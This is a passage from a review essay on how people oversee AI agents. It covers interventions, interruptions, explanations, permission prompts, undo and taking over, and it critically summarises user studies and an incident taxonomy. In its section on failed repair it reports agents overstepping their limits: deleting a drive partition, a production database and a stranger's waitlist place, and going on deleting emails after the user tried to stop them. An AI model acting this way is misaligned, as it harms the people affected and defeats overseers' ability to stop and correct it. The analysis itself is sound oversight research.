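| Handback rate | Share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more step | 1/2 = 0.5 |

All four measures count only steps taken by hand, so none would have changed if she had paused the agent at step 5 and typed "the weekend after". The handback rate also counts her payment as a failure to hand back, although no work remained after step 10. Anyone who tends to step in at the very end will therefore score low on handback, however willing they are to share the work.

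On average, participants took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in an assigned task but only 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they chose themselves. They may have stepped in less on their own tasks because most of these were simple searches, and because they may have picked tasks they thought the agent could manage. Participants also had up to three attempts at each task and chose which one to submit, so some of the worst runs are probably missing.

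These averages do not match the totals that Guo and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper. With 200 runs of each kind, the averages imply about 2,640 agent steps and 500 human steps, but the stated totals are 2,748 and 1,476. The agent figures are close, but the human figures differ by a factor of three, and rounding could account for only about 20 steps. People carried out 35% of all steps according to the totals, and 16% according to the averages. The lower figure seems more likely, because only about one step in eight was an intervention in the data the researchers used to train models to predict interventions. That comparison is also uncertain, since the training data may count steps differently.

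The reasons do not depend on these numbers. Guo and colleagues sorted them into three groups, without saying how common each was:

- Correcting errors: the agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or kept repeating a useless action. In one run it chose a location filter before it had finished the product search.
- Preferences: the agent ignored a condition, such as shoes under $100, or went against one that the person had not stated, as with the brand of toothpaste.
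- Help with difficult websites: the agent could not handle a dropdown menu or a captcha (a test meant to keep out automated visitors), or part of a page failed to load. This group also includes people who took over beforehand because they feared a mistake, especially one they could not undo.

Corrections are prominent in both the CowPilot study and the Claude Code logs, but the two sets of reasons differ in ways that probably reflect the products. Claude Code stops to ask when it lacks a password. CowPilot did not ask for help in this way, so when it met a captcha, the person had to notice and step in. The same obstacle would therefore be recorded as the agent stopping in one dataset and as a human intervention in the other. Slowness is the second most common reason in the logs but not a separate reason in the CowPilot study, even though CowPilot took about a minute and a half on its part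 of a set task and people were on average neutral about whether it had saved them time. People who have agreed to spend an hour or more on a study may be more patient than people at work.

### Four styles of stepping in

Guo and colleagues also looked for types of user. They applied k-means, a standard method that sorts data points into a chosen number of groups so that the members of each group are close together, to the four measures and asked for four groups:

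- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and then usually kept control.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and did many steps themselves, also fairly late, but returned control some of the time.
- Hands-off users left nearly everything to the agent. Guo and colleagues describe them as rarely intervening, but later leave them out of the prediction experiments because their runs contained no interventions.
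- Collaborative users stepped in selectively and earlier, and consistently gave control back.

The differences between people are plausible, and anyone who designs an agent should expect them. The four types are much more tentative. K-means returns four groups whenever it is set to four, whether or not people come in four kinds, and with 20 participants the average group has five members. For the Takeover style, the researchers had only 11 intervention steps to train a model on. The quirk in the handback rate could also create this type by itself. A person who lets the agent fill the basket and then clicks "order" would look like someone who steps in late and refuses to give control back. That person may want to do the last step personally, which doesn't imply distrust of the agent.

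Guo and colleagues call the groups stable. One way to check would be to form the groups from the ten set tasks alone and see whether the same people end up together on their own tasks. A study could also observe the same person when something is at stake, since someone who is hands-off when an agent looks up the most popular baby name of 2015 might be hands-on when it books a flight.

### What happens after an interruption?

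An interruption helps only if the agent acts on it properly. *When Users Change Their Mind* tested this with six language models and 165 tasks on copies of websites such as a forum, a map and an online shop. For each task, a model wrote an altered first request and a later message that restored the original meaning, and the researchers checked these by hand. The message either added something the request had left out, revised a wrong detail or retracted an unnecessary condition. The researchers first let the agent carry out the altered request to count its actions, then replayed the run up to 60% of that length, inserted the message and let the agent continue.

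The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55% of the tasks after an addition (13% without the message), 54% after a revision (2% without it) and 52% after a retraction (30% without it). Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. The weakest model, Mistral Large 3, completed about a fifth of the tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Some tasks would have been too hard for the model even with the right instructions from the start, so the experiment does not show that a strong agent mishandles nearly half of all interruptions. The comparison runs never received the missing information, so they show how much the message helped, not how much was lost because it came late. A third set of runs, with the full request from the beginning, would measure that loss. The researchers also intended every message to be essential, yet Opus completed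 30% of the retraction tasks without it, so in those cases the user had no need to interrupt.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent opens the directions page, fills in a starting point and clicks "Go". The user then adds that the journey should start at Randyland, elsewhere in the city. In the failed run, the agent accepts the message but leaves the old starting point in the form, so it reports the times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changes the starting point and has the site recalculate the route before answering.

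The same could easily happen with the weekend trip. If the woman interrupts at step 7 to give the right date, the agent may reply that it has understood and still pay for the flight it selected earlier. She would end up with the wrong weekend despite catching the error, pausing the agent and explaining the problem clearly. A study that counts interruptions would record this as successful oversight unless it also checks the booking.

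Interruptions occasionally made a model fail a task that it had completed without the message. This happened on one to five tasks per model after an addition, and on five to ten after a retraction. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, failed a task both with and without an addition, it wrote on average about 2,600 more tokens (short pieces of text) in the interrupted run, so the person waited longer for a failed result.

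The researchers also tried several interruptions in a row, each adding information the agent needed. Opus's success rate rose from 21% after one message to 42% after three, as one would hope. DeepSeek V3.1's fell from 21.2% after the second message to 20.6% after the third. The paper presents this as a warning that later messages can interfere with earlier ones, but the drop amounts to one task out of 165.

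People often notice a problem only after the agent has done a good deal of work, so it would be especially useful to know whether late interruptions are harder to handle than early ones. *When Users Change Their Mind* reports that they are harder for smaller models but not for Opus, which completed 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through the run and 57% when it came at four fifths. The result for smaller models is doubtful. In the table behind it, Haiku and DeepSeek have identical scores on every website at three of the four interruption points, which can hardly be a coincidence. Haiku's success rate at the 60% point is 28% in that table but 38% in the paper's main results for additions, so DeepSeek's numbers were probably copied into Haiku's rows by mistake. Mistral's last row is also identical to Qwen3's. Without the doubtful rows, the clearest sign that late messages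 are harder for smaller models is DeepSeek's decline from 30% to 24%, a difference of ten tasks.

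## When do people want an explanation, and of what?

People who ask an agent for an explanation want to learn something, while those who interrupt it often have something to tell it. The agent can keep working when someone asks for an explanation. The woman booking a weekend trip might see the airline's calendar and ask, "Why that Friday?" She might also get an explanation without asking, because many agents display a reasoning trace, a running text in which the model works out what to do next.

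Like an unprompted pause, a question that a user types herself is good evidence of what she wants. When a trace scrolls past while she waits, it is harder to tell what she wants, because she may be reading it closely, checking that the agent hasn't frozen, or thinking about something else.

| Question about | She asks | The agent volunteers | What she can do with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past | "Why did you pick that Friday?" | A summary of its choices | Correct the date or, after the payment, work out what to cancel |
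| The present | "What are you doing now?" | A line saying that it is comparing hotels | Decide whether to keep watching |
| The future | "What will you do next?" | A plan, or a notice that it is about to pay | Stop the payment before it happens |

Real questions can fit more than one row. When an agent asks to delete something, a developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* asks, "why do you want to delete this?", which concerns both a future action and the reasoning behind it. A question can also be a polite complaint. If the agent treats "Why that Friday?" as a complaint, it may change the date when the user only wanted to know the reason.

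### How researchers first measured demand

In the late 2000s, some context-aware applications, which react to things they sense, such as a user's location, could show users what had happened, what the inputs were, and why the application had or had not done something. In scenario studies published in 2009, Brian Lim and Anind Dey found that users wanted to ask a wider range of questions. A later toolkit generated answers to eight types of question. However, scenarios can't show how often people would bother to ask in daily life.

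*Are Explanations Always Important?* (Bunt, Lount and Lauzon, 2012) studied low-stakes systems that people already used. In interviews, 21 people indicated that viewing an explanation tended not to seem worth it, and that they could sometimes make sense of a system without one. Another 14 people then kept a diary for two weeks and reported wanting an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

This is the best-known kind of evidence that people rarely want explanations, but it doesn't transfer easily to agents. A poor recommendation does much less harm than a trip booked for the wrong weekend. A low rate could also add up over a long run. If someone wanted an explanation for 7% of the steps in a 30-step run, they would have about two questions per run, although a diary entry is not the same as a step. *Explanation Interfaces in Intelligent Interactive Systems*, a summary of research by a University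 of Manitoba group, gives more weight to how heavily the usefulness of explanations depends on the context and the individual user.

In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how people's need for an explanation varies when riding in an automated car. In a 40-minute online survey, 18 people watched 38 short driving clips, imagining they were passengers, and rated how necessary an explanation was after each clip on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating varied widely with the situation, from 2.27 for one clip to 8.22 for another.

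Participants also disagreed widely about the same clip. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings spread around their mean, averaged 2.97 per clip. Picking numbers at random would have produced about 2.9. Some of the disagreement probably came from people who wanted explanations for almost everything or almost nothing. Drivers whom the researchers classed as aggressive, for example because they often changed lanes unnecessarily, gave ratings 18% lower than cautious drivers did. Participants disagreed least about a clip of a sudden brake and most about a clip of a car gradually speeding up.

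Shen and colleagues conclude that people tend to agree about emergencies and disagree about ordinary driving. That is plausible, but their evidence is mainly a comparison of those two clips. Of all the types of situation, near crashes correlated most strongly with the ratings, but the correlation was only 0.18. If few clips showed near crashes, their ratings could still differ considerably from those of other clips, because a rare event can't account for much of the variation across all clips.

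The researchers also trained a model to predict from video when people would need an explanation. They measured how often it ranked a moment when people needed one above a moment when they didn't, where 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.68 when they counted only the strongest needs and 0.63 with a lower threshold. If people disagree this much, a system that gives everyone explanations at the same moments will annoy some passengers and leave others without explanations they need.

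The clips contained no explanations and participants could not ask for one, so they only rated explanations they imagined. They also ranked four wordings, which described the car's action with or without the reason, in the first or third person. The rankings showed no reliable preference in 22 of the 38 clips. Earlier research that Shen and colleagues review did find differences. Drivers in a simulator preferred hearing why the car was acting to hearing only what it was doing, and people trusted explanations more when they came before the action. Drivers who heard both the action and the reason drove most safely but felt worse.

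### Questioning an agent's work while it runs

Later studies were able to observe people asking a system about work in progress. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 people at a large technology company who regularly used agents. Each described their last two or three waits for an agent to finish. Ten said they often watched the agent in case it made an error or a wrong assumption. One had caught an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it.

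Watching was usually unrewarding, though. Participants mostly described the traces as illegible, and one said, "I don't know what it's doing." Another often had several questions about the run but no convenient way to ask them. A second chat window lacked the context of the task, so some people started another agent run just to collect the same information again, and a log of the first chat would not include their questions.

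Pu and colleagues therefore built Sidecar, a chat that sits beside the main agent in the same browser tab. A separate, fast model reads the conversation, the trace and the work so far, and typically answers in about a second and a half, but it can't change the work. Under the chat, Sidecar also shows short notes without being asked. Some describe decisions the agent has made that the user never specified, and others suggest ideas worth exploring. A user building a tool to plan shared meals might see a note that the agent has chosen a formula for the number of dishes, then open it to see the code.

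In the experiment, 16 people each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without, in varying order. Eight made short promotional videos and eight built small web tools. The researchers told them to behave as they normally would while waiting, including doing other things. The researchers recorded 119 waits, and the median wait was 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it.

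| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| "My attention drifted away from the task" (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The rise in mental demand remained statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for testing 11 survey questions at once, as did the changes in attention and involvement. The small rise in understanding was not reliable, and neither was the rise in how much people noticed choices they had not asked for. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, the result is disappointing if an explanation tool is meant mainly to improve understanding.

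Staying on the tab is also a poor measure of watching the agent. One participant without Sidecar kept the tab open but picked up a phone. With Sidecar, many said they paid more attention to the side chat than to the code, so an explanation can draw people away from the work it explains. Pu and colleagues report how people responded to Sidecar's explanations of the agent's decisions but don't report how often those explanations were correct. The explanations are another model's interpretation rather than the agent's own reasons.

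Fourteen of the 16 participants used the side chat, sending 54 messages in total. People making videos mostly used it to draft scenes or try out ideas, while people building web tools mostly asked about the agent's decisions or planned what to do next. One of the web tool builders asked why the agent had used a particular software interface for audio. The paper doesn't report how many of the messages asked for an explanation.

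Sidecar showed participants 112 notes unprompted, of which they opened 45 and dismissed five. The other 62 are hard to interpret because people could read a note's headline without clicking. Someone who saw the headline "chose a formula for the number of dishes" and was happy with that had no reason to open the note.

The notes did sometimes lead people to act. Six participants discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realised that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted and stepped in. In the run without Sidecar, the same person understood what the agent was doing only when they saw the finished screen. An explanation can therefore create a wish to interrupt. Other notes showed people what they had left out of their request.

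Participants also valued being able to ask questions without affecting the agent's work. One normally told the main agent not to start coding while they were still thinking, in case it began making changes. Another held back things they wanted to tell the agent because sending them would interrupt it. With many agents, people may therefore keep questions to themselves to avoid disturbing the work.

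The extra mental effort came from interpreting the notes, relating them to the agent's work, and learning the tool. Notes about minor details added to it when they appeared while people were making bigger decisions. One person followed up a suggestion only to see another appear, and felt stuck in a loop of thinking ahead. Part of the effort was welcome because it went into the task itself, but the survey question didn't separate that from the effort of keeping up with Sidecar. Five participants also said they engaged partly because the tool was new, so use might fall once people get used to it.

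### Why do developers skip an agent's reasoning?

The participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* already had reasoning traces in their everyday tools. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, 14 of whom used agents daily, and then surveyed a larger group. The study was mainly about permission requests, which are a sort of explanation given without the user asking, since they tell the user what the agent is about to do.

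About 48% of survey respondents thought they read these requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. Some looked only for the file name (32%) or only at the command or title (25%). One interviewee said having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

Participants checked requests more carefully when more could go wrong. About 77% did so when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost everyone was comfortable with read-only access, but 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Sixty-seven percent were less likely to grant a request that didn't suit the task. To judge whether it does, people need to know why the agent is making the request, and the command alone may not show that.

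Interviewees said they skipped the longer reasoning trace because it took too much time and attention or contained too much information. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. One interviewee felt that following the trace closely would turn them from someone who benefits from AI into someone who maintains it. Another had seen the reasoning disappear as soon as the final answer arrived, and a third found the history of the agent's operations hard to check.

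The same people often wanted to know what their agents had done. Two thirds of survey respondents said they checked traces, logs or the agent's path through the task, and 74% inspected the agent's changes by hand. When asked what they would like, 58% chose lasting information or audit logs, 48% chose greater transparency about the agent's activity, and 46% chose a clearer view of what it had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the file system showing where the agent had been.

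Respondents mostly wanted to know what the agent had done, such as which commands it ran and which files it opened, rather than why. This may be because facts are easier to check than reasons. About 63% of respondents had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed, and one interviewee stepped in whenever an agent reported a change without showing it. A trace may also leave out part of the model's reasoning. But the survey offered a fixed list of answers drawn from the interviews, so it can't show how many people would have asked for reasons if they had answered in their own words.

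### Does ignoring an explanation mean not wanting it?

People who skipped the traces might still have wanted the information but found the explanation too long, badly timed or about the wrong thing.

Suppose that reading the trace takes the woman four minutes and gives her a 5% chance of catching a mistake that would take an hour to fix. Reading it saves her three minutes on average, less than the time it takes, so she is sensible to ignore it. If a single line with the travel dates gives her the same chance in five seconds, she should read it, though she cares about the dates equally in both cases. The interviewees in Bunt and colleagues' study seem to have made a similar calculation when they judged that an explanation would be more trouble than it was worth.

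The practitioner survey is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Its percentages imply that, of the 107 people who answered the relevant questions, 45 sometimes skipped the reasoning and 62 wanted lasting logs. Since 45 and 62 add up to 107, it is possible that nobody did both. That is unlikely, and the interviewees' complaints about length suggest that some people did, but the published totals don't rule it out. A table showing how many of the people who skipped the reasoning also wanted logs would be far more informative than the two percentages.

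Sidecar comes closer to testing whether people are interested in what their agents are doing, because it changed the form of the explanation. People building web tools had a quick chat that couldn't disturb the run, and one of their main uses for it was to ask about the agent's decisions. Most would have had little reason to ask if they had no interest in what the agent was doing. The comparison is imperfect, since Sidecar also helped with new ideas and its users had few other demands on their time. The experiment did not test short explanations separately from the chat or vary when the notes appeared.

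Pu and colleagues cite research by Fernandes and colleagues, who found that wordy reasoning traces can worsen people's performance and leave them with a poor sense of how well they are doing. If so, skipping a trace may sometimes be better, even for someone who has time to read it.

Timing also seems to matter. One Sidecar user working on a travel video had no use for a suggestion about camera speed because it came before there was any video to look at. The same user welcomed a suggestion about a visual effect they were already unsure of. When an agent books a flight, the most important moment is just before the payment, but a trace that covers every step at equal length doesn't make that moment stand out.

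Some people do not want certain explanations. A designer in the Sidecar study saw notes about real gaps in an algorithm but found them irrelevant, because she had deliberately left that part to the agent. She would rather have known where the agent got the spacing and the font. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* usually let the agent run and cared only about the outcome. A shorter or better-timed explanation of the algorithm would probably not have interested either of them.

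## When do people want to undo what an agent has done?

People who check an agent's work only once it has finished may find that the result is wrong. By then it is too late to interrupt the agent, so they can only accept the result or undo it.

A full reversal requires a record of what the agent changed, a way to restore the earlier state, and no effects outside the system that can be restored. Suppose the agent booking the weekend trip deleted a dentist's appointment from the woman's calendar because it clashed with the wrong weekend. If the calendar keeps deleted entries, she can restore the appointment with its original time and notes, which is an exact undo. She can cancel the flight for a refund minus a fee, but this is only compensation, a new action that makes up for part of the first. Nobody can undo the email to her friend once the friend has read it. A second email can correct the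 date, but the friend may already have swapped a shift at work.

Whether an action can be undone depends on timing as well as the type of action. An email does no harm while it is still in the outbox, and a deleted calendar entry can't be restored once the calendar empties its bin.

Even an exact undo can go wrong if something else has changed in the meantime. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) tested reversals in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project. Normally, one command undid the version an agent had saved and restored everything the researchers measured. But if a colleague had saved a later version, the same command removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. A check for later versions prevented this by postponing the undo. In browsers, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box only under some conditions,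 and never from a rich-text editor.

### Building undo into agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal, *GoEX*, for letting people undo an agent's actions. They argue that people can often judge a result more easily than a proposed action, just as tasting a cake is a better test than reading the recipe. They accept that the opposite may be true of an audit report, where the process matters.

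Their software sits between a language model and the services it acts on. To reverse an action, it can carry out an opposite action, which the model usually has to work out. Alternatively, it can return to a saved version or keep a database change provisional until the user accepts it. Saved versions give a firmer guarantee but use more storage or slow the system down. For files and databases, the software can first try out an opposite action on a copy. For web services, it records whether each reversal worked, so that the model is wrong "at most once", though that one failure could still matter if it involves something like a hotel booking.

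When an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues propose limiting the possible damage through permissions, for example by letting an agent read emails but not send them. Some actions can be only partly undone. The paper gives deleting a sent message in Slack, a workplace chat program, as an example of undo, but this fully reverses the action only if nobody has read the message. The paper is a design proposal without a user study, so it gives no evidence that people would use these controls.

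Undo has since become common in coding agents. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), these agents usually rely on copies of files or a Git history separate from the project's own. Cline, an agent that works inside a code editor, saves the project automatically after it changes files or runs commands. The user can then restore the files, the task history or both. If they restore only the files, the task history still describes the work that was undone.

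Undo is less developed for agents that operate apps and websites. *PrecogUI* (2026) describes one that recovers from errors by pressing buttons such as "Back" or "Close", by restoring a saved state where a test environment allows it, or by restarting the task. Of the episodes with a recovery, 70% to 73% resumed successfully without a restart. But the evaluation left out purchases and sent messages because they would have real effects. Such actions may be rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls appear irreversible, but if those calls were spread evenly, about a fifth of 30-step runs would still include at least one.

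### When repair fails

Wang and colleagues give the broadest account of what happens when people need to undo an action and can't. For their November 2026 taxonomy, they searched 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents and sorted the 695 relevant ones into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. In 42 incidents, the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or obtain another meaningful remedy. Agents worked largely on their own in 20 of these, and people were closely involved in the other 22.

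When people were closely involved, the mistake that needed repair was usually a statement. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and a correction lasted only three days. More independent agents took actions that needed undoing. Google's Antigravity, asked to clear one project's temporary files, deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while exploring the booking system, then reported that it could not restore the person's place. An undo button in the user's interface would not have helped the stranger, who had no connection with the user or the agent.

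When an attempt to stop an agent fails, the agent can go on to do more damage that needs reversing. Wang and colleagues count 42 incidents in which an attempt to stop, override or hand over did not restore human control, 17 of them with highly autonomous agents. In the Gmail case, the user's commands from her phone had no effect, and by the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. An Australian telecommunications company's system kept sending technicians to places that didn't need them while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not recall the technicians already on the road. *Voice Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes between interrupting an agent's speech and cancelling its action, since an agent that falls silent may not have cancelled the action it was speaking about.

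Wang and colleagues conclude that designers can't add a way to reverse an agent's action afterwards, because reversal depends on what the action left intact. A coding agent in the Cursor editor took about nine seconds to delete a company's production database and every backup stored with it.

The counts don't show how common these incidents are. The collections favour incidents that reached the news, and neither records whether the outcome could be undone. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed almost 230 incidents, about a quarter of the total. None of the 23 required a new category, so the check supports the taxonomy more than it supports the counts.

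### What does an undo reveal?

Researchers can measure whether people want to undo what an agent has done by counting undo commands, checking how much of its work people keep, or asking them whether they regret what it did.

*Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems* (Akers, Simpson and colleagues, 2009) tested the first measure long before language-model agents existed. Thirty-five people each spent 15 minutes drawing a bridge or a room in Google SketchUp, a 3D modeling program, and pressed a button to report any problem with the software. Afterwards, they watched short clips of the moments around each undo, erase command and report, and explained them to a partner.

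The clips revealed 95 different problems. Undo and erase events together led Akers and colleagues to 74 of them (78%), including 23 of the 25 severe ones. They also found problems that participants had not reported. In 30 of the 52 cases where participants suggested a reason for not reporting a problem, they had blamed themselves rather than the software. Someone who blames their own vague request for an agent's mistake might likewise undo the work without complaining.

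Of 324 usable clips, 64 were false alarms that contained no problem. Erasing produced 63 of these, and an accidental press of the report button produced the other. People often erased lines they had drawn only as guides. No undo was a false alarm, but the study's design made false alarms less likely. Akers and colleagues set precise goals so that participants would have no reason to change their minds, and they counted as problems both slips that people corrected at once and unrelated difficulties that happened to appear in the same clip. People who use agents do change their minds, so an undo is a weaker sign of an agent's error than of a SketchUp problem. *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications*, a later article, reports three experiments that support the method, again for software in which people make things themselves.

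Counting undo and erase commands missed 21 of the 95 problems. In one of these, a person cut a hole in a model and spent ten seconds checking whether it had worked. The method would probably miss more problems with agents, because users can't undo an error they haven't noticed, and a payment may have no undo command. Other users type "put it back the way it was" or repair the work by hand. The size of an undo is also harder to interpret with agents. In SketchUp, people usually reversed something they had just done themselves, but one click in a coding agent can discard half an hour's work, most of which may have been fine.

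The second measure counts agent changes that people discard or rewrite within a set time. If an agent writes 100 lines of code and 70 are still there two weeks later, 30% are gone. Some of those lines may have contained mistakes, but others may have been removed because the requirements changed or the agent improved its own work. A short window misses faults that go unnoticed until later, and a long one includes more ordinary maintenance. Discarding work also doesn't necessarily mean that someone was very distressed. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, one participant discarded work over a failure rated "not at all serious".

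No published figure has turned up for how often people roll back agents' work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes an agent with a single undo command, says that users rarely need to undo anything older than the last dozen or so operations. This is plausible, since people tend to notice a broken file soon after the agent breaks it, but the paper gives no data to support it.

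### Regretting work that was done well

People can also regret an agent's action even when they like the result. *Assistant or Actor?*, by Pochampally, An and Chen of Virginia Tech, uses the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorisation.

In the study, 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. None had used it or a comparable agent before. In sessions of about 45 minutes, the students all did the same five tasks in the same order, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they gave seven ratings from 1 to 5 and described the task's most confusing or risky aspect. The table shows the averages for three of the ratings.

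| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The wish to be asked first was reliably stronger for the email than for any other task. All 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student thought it was risky to send the email without a check, but that the agent had done a good job with the information it had.

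The study is good evidence that these students wanted to see an email before it was sent, but weaker evidence of regret, which they were not asked to rate. The researchers inferred regret from written comments and from the 4.65 in the table, but people can want a preview next time without wishing the last email had not been sent. The question asked for something confusing or risky, so even satisfied participants had a reason to mention the missing preview. The email was also the least successful task, so some students may simply have disliked the result, although the paper says that most found the content adequate or good.

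Whether the agent overstepped is also debatable. The task was to have it write and send an email, and one student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it but still expected a chance to review it first. The schedule task is a clearer example of overstepping because the agent saved a file without mentioning it. This surprised eight of the 20 students, yet the average rating for wanting to be asked first was only 2.55. Perhaps they cared less because an unwanted file is easy to delete.

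Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They mainly compare the email task with the last task, where more was at stake but the agent only identified the file and submitted nothing. This compares taking an action with giving advice, and the researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways. The fixed task order is another problem, because students reached the email task right after a harmless file search. A follow-up could give half of the participants an email system that holds each message for ten minutes and see whether they still want to be asked.

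### Undo afterwards or confirmation beforehand?

No study found so far compares the two directly. Several studies suggest that people like an agent to consult them early. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 39 of 48 participants preferred confirming the work at chosen points during the run, while seven preferred confirming it once at the end. Checking during the run saved the most time when the agent made its mistake early. All ten participants in *Morae* (2025) preferred an agent that paused to let them choose over two other agents, including OpenAI's Operator. With the pausing agent, they made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 3.0 using Operator.

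*Semantic Commit* (2025) studied people updating the written instructions that an AI system keeps in its memory. To the researchers' surprise, participants preferred to find out what a change would conflict with before the system edited anything. Coding tools tend to make the edits first and then show them for review.

These studies compare how and when to involve the user. Participants may have preferred early involvement because the alternative was to discover a mistake late. They might feel differently if they could easily and reliably undo what the agent had done.

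A simple calculation shows what such a comparison would have to measure. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if the error stands, and *R* the cost of reversing it. The woman catches the error at an approval prompt with probability *q*, or notices it afterwards, in time to reverse it, with probability *d*. If she relies on only one of these safeguards and answering the prompt costs *c*, asking first is better when

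*c* < *p* [*dR* + (*q* − *d*)*L*].

Suppose that *p* is 5%, and that she would catch 60% of errors at a prompt but 80% in the finished result. For the calendar, a lasting error loses her an hour and an undo takes a minute. The right-hand side is then negative, so she should rely on undo even if answering the prompt takes no time. For the flight, suppose a lasting error is as bad for her as losing 300 minutes, and cancelling is as bad as losing 120. Answering a prompt is then worthwhile if it takes up to 1.8 minutes.

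Patil and colleagues' argument for checking results implies that *d* is often larger than *q*. If they are right, people who insist on approving every small reversible step may be choosing the less effective safeguard. Once someone has read an email, reversing it is no better than leaving the error alone, so *R* equals *L* and the right-hand side becomes *pqL*. The prompt then helps only to the extent that the user pays attention to it, and in Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action still let through 40% of those that went beyond the task.

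## When do people want to do the task themselves or reach a human being?

In direct contact, the person bypasses the agent, whereas approval prompts and undo buttons leave the work with it. The woman booking a weekend trip might set the date in the airline's calendar herself because she thinks she will get it right, or because she prefers to do it. She might also ring the hotel because a clerk may be able to do something that neither she nor the agent can, such as waiving a cancellation fee.

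### Trust in the machine, confidence in oneself

The classic account of people taking over from automation comes from John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant in the early 1990s. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes one of these experiments. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials over three days. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

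People's confidence in themselves also helped explain when they switched to manual control. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments in which operators rated both their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. They tended to use the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and to work by hand when the reverse was true.

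The table applies this rule to the trip, with invented ratings from 1 to 10 and the assumption that the woman takes over whenever the difference is negative.

| Situation | *T* | *S* | *T* − *S* | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has just started | 7 | 5 | +2 | She leaves it to the agent |
| She sees that it has picked the wrong Friday | 4 | 5 | −1 | She takes over |
| She sees the same mistake, but the site is in a language she reads badly | 4 | 2 | +2 | She leaves it to the agent |
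| There is no mistake, but she booked the same flight for a colleague yesterday | 7 | 9 | −2 | She takes over |

Takeovers are a poor measure of an agent's errors, as the last two rows show. She tolerates a mistake in one case and takes over from an agent that has made none in the other.

Operators did not all switch at zero, so Lee's statistical model included a personal bias for or against automation. His third experiment found that these biases matched people's general attitudes towards automation. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. This is an impressive fit, but trust and self-confidence may not explain all of it. The personal biases absorb stable differences between people, and habit can also improve the fit of a model that follows the same person over many trials, since someone who ran a pump by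 hand on the last trial will probably do so on the next.

Habit seems to keep people mostly in manual control, not in automatic control. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) examined what operators did before severe accidents. Operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort doesn't explain this. Someone who takes over from an agent and never hands control back, like the takeover users in the study by Guo and colleagues, may therefore be acting out of habit rather than distrust.

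### Does the rule hold up?

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the rule on a larger scale. In the first of her three experiments, 155 students ran an imaginary warehouse. They had to send off each truck within three seconds of its filling up while also matching package barcodes. An automatic alert could signal when a truck was full, but it was wrong on two of every 15 trucks. The students tried an easy and a difficult version of the barcode task, each with and without the alert, and after each version they chose whether to have the alert for another round.

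Self-confidence exceeded trust by the most among students who refused the alert both times, by less among those who accepted it once, and by the least among those who accepted it twice. Trust alone distinguished the students who refused it both times from the rest, but not those who accepted it once from those who accepted it twice.

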